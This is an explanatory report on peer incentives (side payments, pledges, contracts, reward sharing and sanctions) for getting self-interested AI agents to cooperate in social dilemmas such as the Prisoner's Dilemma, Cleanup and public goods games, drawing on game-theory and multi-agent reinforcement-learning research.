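# Peer incentives for cooperation among self-interested AI agents

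## What problem are peer incentives meant to solve?

Peer incentives are payments, promises, contracts and penalties that AI agents use to change one another's behavior. Researchers study them as a remedy for a failure that can arise when agents work for different owners. Each agent serves its own owner well, but the outcome is worse for every owner than if the agents had cooperated. This happens because each agent loses more by cooperating than it gets back. The subject draws on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

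*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose in the evening and cancel the rest. This serves the user well, but if every assistant does it, the tables are gone by noon and the restaurants sit half empty after the cancellations. No assistant can fix this alone, because if it books only one table, its user loses that choice and the town stays about as overbooked as before. The stakes are higher when companies deploy agents that use or manage communication networks, web services, roads or natural resources. In simulations of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, even the best language models of 2024 kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Making each agent more faithful to its owner does not help because, as Hammond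 and colleagues point out, even perfectly aligned agents will come into conflict if their owners' interests diverge.

Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting because the agents' interests partly agree (everyone wants tables to be available) and partly conflict (everyone wants to hold several). A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each agent does better by defecting, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates.

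### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

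If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting yields 1 more in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The same holds for the column player, so two players who consider only their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each.

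Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If one player switches from mutual defection, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone raises its payoff from 2 to 3. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and this one has the lowest social welfare of any outcome in the table. Social welfare, the usual measure, is the sum of all agents' payoffs. It is 4 under mutual cooperation, 3 when one player defects and 2 when both do.

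A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation meets this definition, but moving from a lone defection to mutual cooperation does not, because the defector's payoff drops from 3 to 2. If the players can transfer payoff between them, however, they could split the total of 4 from mutual cooperation into 3.5 and 0.5, which leaves both better off than they were with 3 and 0. Work on payments between agents focuses so much on the total partly because, when payoffs are transferable, a larger total can always be divided so that everybody gains.

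In the table, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and raises the other's payoff by 2, whatever the other player does. Because the recipient gains more than the cooperator loses, a payment from the recipient to the cooperator could leave both better off than if the cooperator had defected. The next section shows how large that payment must be.

Other games share this structure with different payoffs. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard test. Write R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, T for the temptation payoff of a lone defector and S for the "sucker" payoff of a lone cooperator. A two-player game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. T > R is called greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. P > S is called fear,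 because a player would rather defect than be the only one to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both (3 > 2 and 1 > 0). Chicken has only greed. Stag Hunt has only fear, so its players will cooperate once they are confident that the others will too. This test is slightly wider than the definition above, since defecting is not always the better choice in Chicken or Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the hardest of these cases and is still a standard one. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses it together with the Traveler's Dilemma, the Trust Game and the Public Goods Game.

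### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Much of the experimental work uses agents that learn instead of agents that reason about a table. A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Learning adjusts the policy so as to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, one common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

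Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the step size. The procedure does not use the other agents' rewards. The agent treats any other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing as they learn. A reward given by another agent is added to r, and it changes behaviour only if it changes which actions earn the most over time.

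Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea of a social dilemma to this setting. In real dilemmas, cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour, such as fishing moderately for a season, and agents have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. A sequential social dilemma is therefore a game over many time steps together with two sets of policies, one counted as cooperating and the other as defecting. The researchers let policies from the two sets play each other, enter the average long-run rewards in a two-by-two table and check the inequalities above. This takes some judgement, because cooperativeness comes in degrees and somebody has to choose the cut-off. In one of their games, two players gather apples and can knock each other out with a beam. Leibo and colleagues counted frequent use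 of the beam as defection, and found that agents learned to use it more when apples were scarce.

The most common environment in work on peer incentives is Cleanup, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five agents move about a grid that contains an apple field and, some distance away, a river. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. As waste accumulates in the river, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Every episode begins just past that level, so no apples grow until someone cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and while one agent cleans, the others can collect the apples its work made possible. As long as some agents clean, any one of them would earn more by leaving for the field, but if they all leave, nobody earns anything.

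To confirm that this is a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues disabled the cleaning action for some agents, gave the rest a small group reward to make them clean, and compared the payoffs for each number of cooperators. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to find a good collective outcome. Cleanup is harder than the Prisoner's Dilemma in a way that matters for any incentive, because the benefit of cleaning arrives late, in another part of the map and mostly to others. A learner therefore has trouble connecting cleaning with its result, even when making that connection would be in its interest.

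### How peer incentives differ from other remedies

A peer incentive is a reward or penalty that one agent directs at another to change its behaviour. The field calls this "peer incentivization", as in *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024), where agents exchange tokens that act as rewards. Three older remedies for the same dilemmas each require something that a population of independently owned agents may lack.

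A central authority can pay or fine the agents. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planning agent to a game between two simple learners. The planner observes their actions and hands out extra rewards and penalties, which it chooses by calculating how they will alter each learner's next update. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, the learners ended up in mutual cooperation 98.7% of the time, against 0.004% without the planner. When the planner was switched off and training continued, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48%, since the underlying game still rewarded defection. In Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, it stayed at 99.6%. When the planner could only move reward from one player to the other, without adding or destroying any, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached 91.4%. Payments between peers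 face the same restriction, called budget balance, because they only move value between agents and no outside treasury adds to them.

Baumann's planner in its basic form needs access to the learners' internal parameters. A later central method, *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023), does not. It estimates from the record of play which action would be best for the group and which would be best for the individual, and adjusts the incentives until the two coincide. In a two-player version of Cleanup, it matched the total reward of agents that share everything they earn, though results became erratic late in training unless the experimenters periodically restarted the learners. So central incentives can work, at least in small games, but someone has to be in a position to impose them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, raises two objections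 in its course material, *Cooperative Infrastructure*. Many environments have no one in control, and where someone is in control, that party may not want to promote cooperation. The course invites students to consider social media companies in this light.

Another remedy is to build agents that care about one another. Hughes and colleagues did this in Cleanup by subtracting from an agent's reward whenever it was ahead of the others, a crude model of guilt. In groups of five such agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group did well. But this required nearly every agent to feel guilt, and Hughes and colleagues describe these agents as "quite exploitable", since other owners' agents can collect the apples that their cleaning makes possible. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) note that such motives may not be rational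 for a self-interested party to adopt. This seems right, because a designer can give them to every agent in a laboratory population but can't make competitors include them in their own agents.

Repeated play and reputation can support cooperation without changing the agents' motives. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make its cooperation depend on the other's, as in Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move. Yet in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, neither player has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. With no known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but the folk theorem implies that there are infinitely many others. Willis and colleagues stress that bad equilibria remain and that players may disagree over which good one to settle on. They add that a partner who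 is quietly shirking can be hard to notice. Reputation extends the same logic to strangers by letting them see each other's records, but it requires stable identities, which can't be assumed for software that anyone can copy and rename.

A payment, by contrast, changes the payoffs of the current game, so it can in principle work between strangers who meet only once. The table shows several forms of payment, using Cleanup as the example.

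| Form | What an agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Transfers reward during play, with no prior promise | An agent in the field passes some reward to one it has seen cleaning |
| Pledge | Binds itself, alone and before play, to make a side payment (a transfer that depends on the actions played) | An agent promises a fixed sum for every patch of waste that another removes |
| Contract | Proposes a set of side payments that takes effect only if the affected agents accept | All five agree that those who eat without cleaning will pay those who clean |
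| Share of reward | Commits a proportion of its own future reward to another | An agent signs over a fifth of its apples to the cleaner |
| Sanction | Imposes a penalty, usually at some cost to itself | An agent gives up 1 to fine a free-rider 50, as the rules of Cleanup allow |

Unlike the other peer incentives, a share of reward does not depend on any particular action. It gives the recipient a stake in the giver's success. Willis and colleagues find this attractive because the agents agree on the share only once, whereas payments for individual actions require them to specify an amount for every combination of actions in every state.

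Peer incentives overlap with the older remedies more than these definitions suggest. Groups also use sanctions to enforce norms, and a pledge or contract must be binding, which may require a court or software that all parties trust. The Foundation's course presents formal contracting as an example of centralised infrastructure, while its funding priorities list contracting between agents under peer incentives. An incentive counts as a peer incentive if the agents themselves choose it and supply it from their own resources, though the machinery that enforces it may well be shared.

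### What a good method would have to achieve

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding priorities, in *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, set out three tests for a peer incentive method. If every agent adopts the method, the outcome should have high social welfare, at least with high probability. Universal adoption should be an equilibrium, so that no agent gains by abandoning the method while the others keep it. The method should also still work when some agents do not adopt it.

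Two trivial policies for the Prisoner's Dilemma show why all three tests are needed. "Always cooperate" produces the maximum welfare of 4 if both players adopt it, but either player gains by defecting, and a player who keeps cooperating against a defector gets 0. "Always defect" is an equilibrium and guarantees its user at least 1, but welfare is only 2 when both players use it. A useful peer incentive has to combine the welfare of "always cooperate" with the stability of "always defect". For many published methods, the only reported result is the welfare when every agent in the experiment runs the same algorithm, which is little evidence of how the method would do on the other two tests.

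The Cooperative AI Foundation also states that it does not expect to fund work in which agents share rewards, or which otherwise assumes control over how every agent is designed or trained. This is because separate companies will train the agents for separate purposes, and a company that profits from defection has no reason to accept a design that prevents it. Hammond and colleagues argue that an intervention which requires all agents to use the same learning algorithm, or which rewrites their objectives, is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop them independently. Anyone who did control every agent could also remove the dilemma entirely by giving each agent the sum of all rewards as its objective. Read strictly, the exclusion would also cover the voluntary reward shares of Willis and colleagues. It is probably better read as applying to sharing that the agents did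 not agree to, since an agent that gives up a fifth of its reward because it expects to profit is still self-interested, while one whose designer built in the transfer is not.

Even so, the exclusion may be somewhat too strict. Hammond and colleagues think that developers could train some conflict-prone dispositions out of their models, such as vengefulness or a habit of seeing every interaction as zero-sum, and they note that many agents may run on the same underlying model. A single developer's choices could then affect a large part of the population without anyone controlling all of it. That would make some dilemmas milder, but an owner who stands to gain from defection could still instruct an agent to defect or pick a different agent.

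## How large must a payment be, and who can afford it?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A payment for cooperating must therefore be more than 1 to persuade the recipient and less than 2 for the payer to profit. That margin is comfortable, but it depends on the payoffs, who else is paying and the size of the group.

### When both players pay

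Suppose each player has bound itself to pay an amount t whenever the other cooperates. The table then becomes:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Row player defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When t exceeds 1, cooperation is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy and both players end up with 2. The two payments then cancel, but each player must still have enough to pay what it promised.

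An outsider who wanted the same result would have to spend money. *K-Implementation* (2011) analyses an interested party that promises players extra payoffs for certain outcomes but can't make them pay anything. In this game, the party would have to pay each cooperator at least 1, or 2 in total, which is as much as mutual cooperation adds to social welfare.

The same reasoning works for any Prisoner's Dilemma, using the four payoffs from the previous section: T for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. By cooperating, the recipient gives up T − R if the payer cooperates and P − S if the payer defects. *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate* (Qin, 2005) shows that a payment above both amounts makes cooperation strictly dominant. The upper limit is R − S, because a payer who cooperates gains this much when the other player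 also cooperates. If the players have the same payoffs, T − R is smaller than R − S exactly when 2R > T + S, which is one of the conditions in the standard test for a social dilemma.

In the game above both lower bounds equal 1, but they can differ widely. In one of Qin's examples, the first player's payoffs are T = 13, R = 11, P = 8 and S = 2, so it loses 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and 6 by cooperating with a defector. The second player's payoffs are 11, 9, 7 and 0, so its losses are 2 and 7. If each pays the other 3 for cooperating, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, so the game is now a Stag Hunt. To ensure that both cooperate whatever they expect of each other, the first player must be offered more than 6 and the second more than 7. Both can afford this, since R − S is 9 for each of them. But a payer would rather not offer more than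 it has to, as Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) point out, and the next section discusses whether self-interested players would arrive at suitable offers.

### When only one player pays

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a player who commits to an action and to a set of payments before the others move. With two players, the price of any outcome is easy to find. The payer must make up the difference between what the other player would earn from the desired action and what it would earn from its best alternative. The payer calculates this for every outcome and chooses the one that leaves it with the most. For the Prisoner's Dilemma the calculation gives:

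| Payer's own action | Action it wants from the other | Payment needed | Payer ends with | Other ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The payer does best by defecting and paying the other player to cooperate. If it pays slightly more than 1, the other player strictly prefers to cooperate and the payer keeps almost 2. The payer doesn't need to commit to defecting, because defection is still its dominant action when nobody pays it to cooperate. Both players do better than under mutual defection, though the recipient gains very little. Joint welfare is 3 instead of the 4 from mutual cooperation, and the recipient bears nearly all of the shortfall because the payer still gets almost 2. To reach 4, the players need to pay each other.

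A lone payer can't always afford even this much. A payer who defects gains T − P if the other player cooperates, while the cooperator loses P − S. In Qin's example, the second player would gain 4 by defecting while the first cooperated, but would have to pay the first player 6.

With three or more players, the recipients also react to one another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that finding the best payments is then NP-hard, so no known method solves all large games of this kind quickly. This holds even when the payer has no action of its own to choose. The problem is hard in general, but not in every game. If cooperating costs a player the same amount whatever the others do, as in the public goods game below, the payment that makes cooperating dominant equals that cost.

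### Giving away a share of the reward

Each player could instead hand over a fixed share of whatever it earns, rather than paying for particular actions. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma keep a proportion s of their rewards and give the rest to each other. A player who cooperates still gives up 1, of which it would have kept only s. It also raises the other's reward by 2 and receives 2(1 − s) of that increase. Cooperation is therefore dominant when 2(1 − s) > s, or s < 2/3, which means each player must give away more than a third of its reward. At exactly a third, a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

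If only one player gives away part of its reward, it has to give a larger share. The other player keeps the full benefit of defecting, so it will cooperate only if it receives more than half of the giver's reward. The giver still defects, earns 3 and keeps nearly 1.5. This is less than the nearly 2 it would have kept by paying for cooperation directly, because the share also applies to the 1 that the giver would have earned anyway.

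Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) turned the threshold for s into a measure of how hard a dilemma is to resolve. They count a dilemma as resolved only if the outcome with the highest social welfare is dominant. In their basic scheme, all n players keep the same proportion s and divide the rest equally among the others, so player i ends up with

r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other players' rewards).

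The largest s that resolves the dilemma is called the "symmetrical self-interest level". It can't fall below 1/n, because when s is 1/n everyone receives the average reward and so wants to maximize the total. The level is 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and colleagues use, which has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and 2/3 in their versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt. By this measure, the Prisoner's Dilemma is the easiest of the three to resolve, because defecting gains a player 1 and loses the other player 3, compared with a loss of 2 in the critical cases of Chicken and Stag Hunt.

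Equal sharing can be wasteful because it rewards players who have no influence on the giver. Willis and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the "general self-interest level", which lets each player choose how much to give to each other player. The shares form a matrix whose rows sum to 1. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, searches for the matrix that maximises the smallest share that any player keeps. For each player and each combination of the others' actions, one constraint requires that the player gain nothing by defecting once transfers are counted.

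The improvement can be large. Willis and colleagues extend their Prisoner's Dilemma to groups in which a player always gains 1 by defecting and always produces a benefit of 3 for others by cooperating. The table applies their formulas to three group sizes and shows the share of its own reward each player can keep under the best arrangement.

| Who benefits when a player cooperates | 3 players | 10 players | 100 players |
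|---|---|---|---|
| All the others, equally | 60% | 25% | 3% |
| One other player only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When the benefit is spread over everyone, each co-player receives a small part of it and passes only a small part of that to the cooperator, so players in a large group must give away nearly everything. When the benefit goes to one player, only that player needs to share with the cooperator, and group size makes no difference. In an intermediate case, where players sit in a circle and their influence halves with each step, the share they keep falls towards 43% as the group grows.

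Larger groups are harder here because a fixed benefit is divided among more players. Apt and Schäfer (2011) use an older measure in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*: the smallest fraction of social welfare that each player must be offered before the best outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. For an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, this fraction is c/(b(n − 1) − c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to each other player. It shrinks as the group grows because each added player also receives b. Payments for actions also scale better than shares. In the first row of the table, a cooperator needs just over 1 in total however many players there are, and the others jointly gain 3. The others can direct their payments to whoever cooperated, provided they can observe who did.

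Players may not accept the minimal transfer. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can defect and earn 4, but gets only 3 under the agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where Willis and colleagues tripled one player's payoffs, mutual cooperation pays 9 and 3 without transfers, but the transfers that resolve the game leave both players with 6. The richer player might well object, even though it would get only 3 under mutual defection. Computation is also a limit, since the program's running time roughly tripled with each added player, from 0.02 seconds for eight players to 86 seconds for seventeen.

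Games that unfold over time usually have no payoff table to feed into such a program, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the symmetrical level by experiment in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first trained agents that kept all their rewards, adding them to the environment one at a time. They then lowered the share kept in steps until the total reward was statistically as good as the best they had measured. With seven agents in Cleanup, the estimate was 25% to 29%. In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow more slowly the more of them agents pick, it was 29% to 33%. At the 25% setting in Cleanup, an agent still gets twice as much reward from an apple it collects as from one collected by any other agent. In a recorded run, one agent cleaned full-time, picking no apples and getting its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

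These figures are rough. They rest on five training runs per environment, and in Cleanup the 29% setting narrowly failed the test (p = 0.06, with a cut-off of 0.1). They also measure what it takes to lead agents out of selfish habits, since agents without such habits learned to cooperate while keeping somewhat more of their own rewards. In a third environment, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help. The mushrooms that benefit everyone were also the better choice for a purely selfish agent, because eating them makes more of them grow, but the agents learned this only when the researchers added players gradually. A poor collective result therefore does not prove that there is a social dilemma. The agents may have failed to learn what is good for them, in which case a payment may not address the cause.

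### When cooperation benefits a whole group

The public goods game in *CoopEval* has three players, who each start with 1 and either contribute it or keep it. The game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally among all three. Everyone ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if nobody does. Each contribution returns 0.5 to every player, so the contributor has a net loss of 0.5 and the other two gain 0.5 each.

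A player who wants to buy another's contribution must pay 0.5 for it and gains 0.5 from it. A lone payer only breaks even, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it nearly doubled its payoff. More generally, with n players and a multiplier m, contributing costs a player 1 − m/n and gives each other player m/n. A lone payer profits if

m/n > 1 − m/n, or m > n/2.

The game is a dilemma whenever m lies between 1 and n. A lone payer can profit in only part of that range, and in large groups only when the multiplier is very high. With ten players and a multiplier of 1.5, a contributor loses 0.85 and each other player gains 0.15, so at least six of the others would have to pool their money to cover the loss. All the others together can always afford to cover it, because their combined gain exceeds the contributor's loss by m − 1.

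Sharing rewards works here too if everybody takes part. Willis and colleagues (2025) show that contributing becomes the best choice once each player keeps less than m/n of its reward, which is half in the three-player game. They also consider a public good with diminishing returns, where the multiplier drops above a certain level of contribution. A transfer too small for full cooperation may then still lead players to contribute up to that level.

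However, the cooperation that these payments produce benefits everyone in the group, including those who paid nothing. Suppose that each of the three players promises 0.25, plus a tiny amount to break ties, to each other player who contributes. All three contribute, the payments cancel and everyone ends with 1.5. Now suppose that the third player promises nothing, and the first two compensate by raising their payments to each other to 0.5 while still paying the third 0.25 each. All three still contribute, but the first two end with 1.25 each and the third with 2, which is what a lone free-rider earns in the original game. The first two may accept this, since 1.25 is better than the 1 they would get without payments.

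This free-rider problem can be milder than the original one. If the promises only just cover the price, a player who withdraws its promise also loses the contribution, giving up a gain of 0.5 to save 0.25. Players are still tempted to withdraw and let somebody else make up the difference. When m is above n/2, any one player could profitably pay the whole price, so each has a reason to wait for another to do it. In a large group with a low multiplier, many players have to pay at once, and each may doubt that its own promise will determine whether the contribution is made. Groups that rely on punishment have a similar difficulty, because punishing a free-rider lowers the punisher's own payoff and benefits everyone else.

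## Will self-interested agents offer the right payments?

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase gave the best-known reason to think that self-interested agents will offer the right payments. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm and do more damage to the crops than the rancher gains by letting them roam. If the law forbids trespass, the rancher restrains the herd. If the law allows it, the farmer pays the rancher to do so, at a price between the rancher's gain and the farmer's loss. The cattle stay off the crops either way, but the law decides who bears the cost. The argument assumes clear property rights, costless bargaining and two parties who know all the relevant facts. A later section drops the last assumption.

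Coase's argument holds up well when only one party causes harm. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) analyses a steel mill whose output hurts a laundry. The laundry has to compensate the mill for producing less, and it keeps whatever gain is left over. It therefore chooses the payment that maximises the total gain, which leads to the efficient outcome, the one with the highest social welfare. Charness and colleagues summarise laboratory tests, beginning in the 1980s, that also support the argument. One subject controlled a choice that affected both, and pairs who could negotiate payments generally did so effectively. In a social dilemma, however, each player both causes harm and suffers it, so each is both a buyer and a seller of cooperation.

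### Why matching pledges unravel

Jackson and Wilkie model the two-sided case as a game with two stages. In the first stage, all players announce their pledges at the same time. A pledge can depend on everyone's actions, including those of the player who makes it. Players can promise payments but can't threaten to take anything away, and everyone sees the pledges and knows that they are binding. In the second stage, the players choose their actions. If they play the combination of actions x, player i receives

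Uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ [tⱼᵢ(x) − tᵢⱼ(x)].

Here vᵢ(x) is player i's payoff in the original game, tⱼᵢ(x) is what player j pledged to pay i if x is played, and tᵢⱼ(x) is what i pledged to pay j. An outcome is supportable if it can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onwards. This requirement rules out plans that depend on a player later acting against its own interest.

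The main example is a public good. Each of two players can provide one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth 3.

| | Column player contributes | Column player does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row player does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both contribute, the column player could gain 2 by stopping, and the row player would then lose 3. The row player would therefore do better to pledge 2 for the column player's contribution than to lose 3, and the column player can reason in the same way. If both pledge 2, contributing is at least as good as not contributing whatever the other does, and both can end with 2, which is as far as Coase's reasoning would go.

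But suppose the column player has pledged 2 and the row player reconsiders its own pledge. Jackson and Wilkie show that it can do better by promising the column player slightly more than 1, say 1.1, for every contribution that either of them makes. The payoffs become:

| | Column player contributes | Column player does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row player does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

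By promising to pay when it contributes, the row player gives back 1.1 of the 2 it would have received. The remaining 0.9 doesn't cover the cost of contributing, which is at least 1, so the row player won't contribute. The column player can foresee this, but it still contributes, because it gets 0.1 by contributing and collecting the 1.1, and 0 by not contributing. The row player ends with 2.9 instead of 2, the column player with 0.1, and social welfare falls from 4 to 3.

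The column player has the same opportunity, so the matching pledges are not an equilibrium. The game's only equilibria are inefficient ones in which players choose their pledges at random. Jackson and Wilkie point out that donors do sometimes offer to match any contribution, including their own, so a pledge that covers one's own contribution is less contrived than it may look.

### Which two-player dilemmas can pledges solve?

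The general result depends on what Jackson and Wilkie call a player's solo payoff. This is the most that a player could secure if nobody else were able to make pledges. If its pledge leaves several equilibria in the second stage, the calculation assumes the one that is worst for it:

solo payoff of i = sup over i's pledges of (min over the resulting equilibria of i's expected payoff).

The formula uses a supremum, or least upper bound, because a player can often get as close as it likes to the value without reaching it. In the contribution game, the solo payoff is 3, and a player can keep almost 3 by contributing nothing and paying the other player slightly more than 1 to contribute.

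With two players, an outcome is supportable only if each receives at least its solo payoff, because a player can always neutralise the other's pledges by promising the same amounts back, and then add the pledge it would have made on its own. In the contribution game, the best outcome is not supportable because the players would need at least 3 each, or 6 in total, and it is worth only 4. The exact condition is slightly stricter, because some outcomes need pledges to sustain them, and those pledges can increase what the other player can secure. Jackson and Wilkie therefore recalculate each solo payoff with the other player's minimum necessary pledges already in force. An outcome is supportable exactly when both players get at least these modified amounts.

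For a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs for both players, the condition reduces to a simple comparison. A player acting alone defects and pays the other P − S to cooperate, which leaves it with T − (P − S). This is no more than R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, if

T − R ≤ P − S.

So pledges can support cooperation when the gain from exploiting a cooperator is no larger than the loss from cooperating with a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma at the start of this report just meets this condition, since both amounts are 1. Each player could secure almost 2 alone, and mutual cooperation is the only outcome that gives both of them 2. The contribution game fails, because the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, so knowing that a situation is one isn't enough to tell whether pledges can support cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie find that dilemmas over shared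 resources generally fail too, because a player can profit by paying others to use less of the resource while using a lot itself.

Pledges can even spoil a game that has a good equilibrium without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with an asymmetric version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Column player swerves | Column player goes straight |
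|---|---|---|
| **Row player swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row player goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

In the best outcome, the row player swerves and the column player goes straight. This is a Nash equilibrium with a total payoff of 3. Suppose the row player pledges to pay 20 if this outcome occurs. Its payoff from the outcome would drop to −19, so going straight becomes its best action whatever the column player does. The column player then has to swerve to avoid the crash, and the payoffs are 2 and 0. The row player gains 1 and the column player loses 2. The row player never has to pay the 20, so it gives up nothing as long as the pledge is credible. This is close to using a pledge as a threat, which a later section on misuse covers.

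The column player could do the same in reverse by pledging a large sum if it swerves while the row player goes straight. Each player could therefore secure at least 2 on its own, but no outcome has a total payoff as high as 4. By Jackson and Wilkie's condition, no outcome of this game is supportable, including the one the players might well have reached if pledges had been impossible.

### Three or more players

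The results are much more favourable with at least three players. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every Nash equilibrium of the original game then remains an equilibrium when players can make pledges. They also prove that players can support any outcome that gives each of them at least as much as one of these equilibria.

The difference comes from a player's ability to bind itself. A player can convince others that it won't take a certain action by promising to pay each of them a very large sum, M, if it does. A single opponent could cancel the effect by promising M back. With two opponents, either one would have to promise 2M to cancel it but would receive only M, for a net loss of M. Players can use such commitments to hold each other to a good outcome, with the original equilibrium as the penalty if someone fails to make the expected pledge.

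In the three-player public goods game of the previous section, full contribution can therefore be sustained in equilibrium, even though a player who pays alone can only break even. If one player withdrew its pledge in the hope that the others would make up the difference, the others would stop contributing. However, contributing nothing also remains an equilibrium, and the theorems do not predict which of the two the players will reach.

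Jackson and Wilkie show that adding a third player with no choices to make and no payoff of its own is enough for two others to support any outcome that both like at least as much as an existing equilibrium. In practice, the third player could be an escrow service that holds deposits and returns them according to what the other two did. Such arrangements are vulnerable to collusion. If all players but one coordinate their pledges, they can cancel whatever the remaining player promises, and the difficulties of the two-player case largely return.

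### Taking turns and making offers conditional

Jackson and Wilkie doubt that making offers one after another would do much to avoid the problem, because a player who can respond to the other's pledges can still secure its solo payoff. However, *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, with two players, alternating offers allow more efficiency of a certain type than simultaneous ones.

Taking turns can also discourage players from making the first offer. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Whoever goes first has to promise more than 3 to make the other player cooperate. If it then defects, it keeps less than 2. The other player could pay it just over 1 to cooperate, but it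 would still end up with only about 2. Both players would get 3 from mutual defection, so neither wants to make the first offer. Simultaneous pledges could work here, because the gain from exploiting a cooperator is 1 and the loss from being exploited is 3.

Goranko and Turrini solve this with conditional offers. One player offers the other 3 for cooperating, and the offer lapses unless the other promises 3 in return. The agreement covers only the payments, so both players can still defect afterwards. Such an offer is close to a contract, the subject of the next section.

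### Cancelling pledges or making them in small steps

Geffner and colleagues look for rules that would make pledges safe in games of any kind. They use this example:

| | Column player plays A | Column player plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row player plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

In the only equilibrium, both players play A and get 0. If both played B, their payoffs would total 7, but the column player would need compensation. With ordinary pledges, the row player has no reason to pay more than 1, because that raises the column player's payoff from −3 to −2, which is enough to make both playing B an equilibrium. The column player would then be worse off than without any negotiation.

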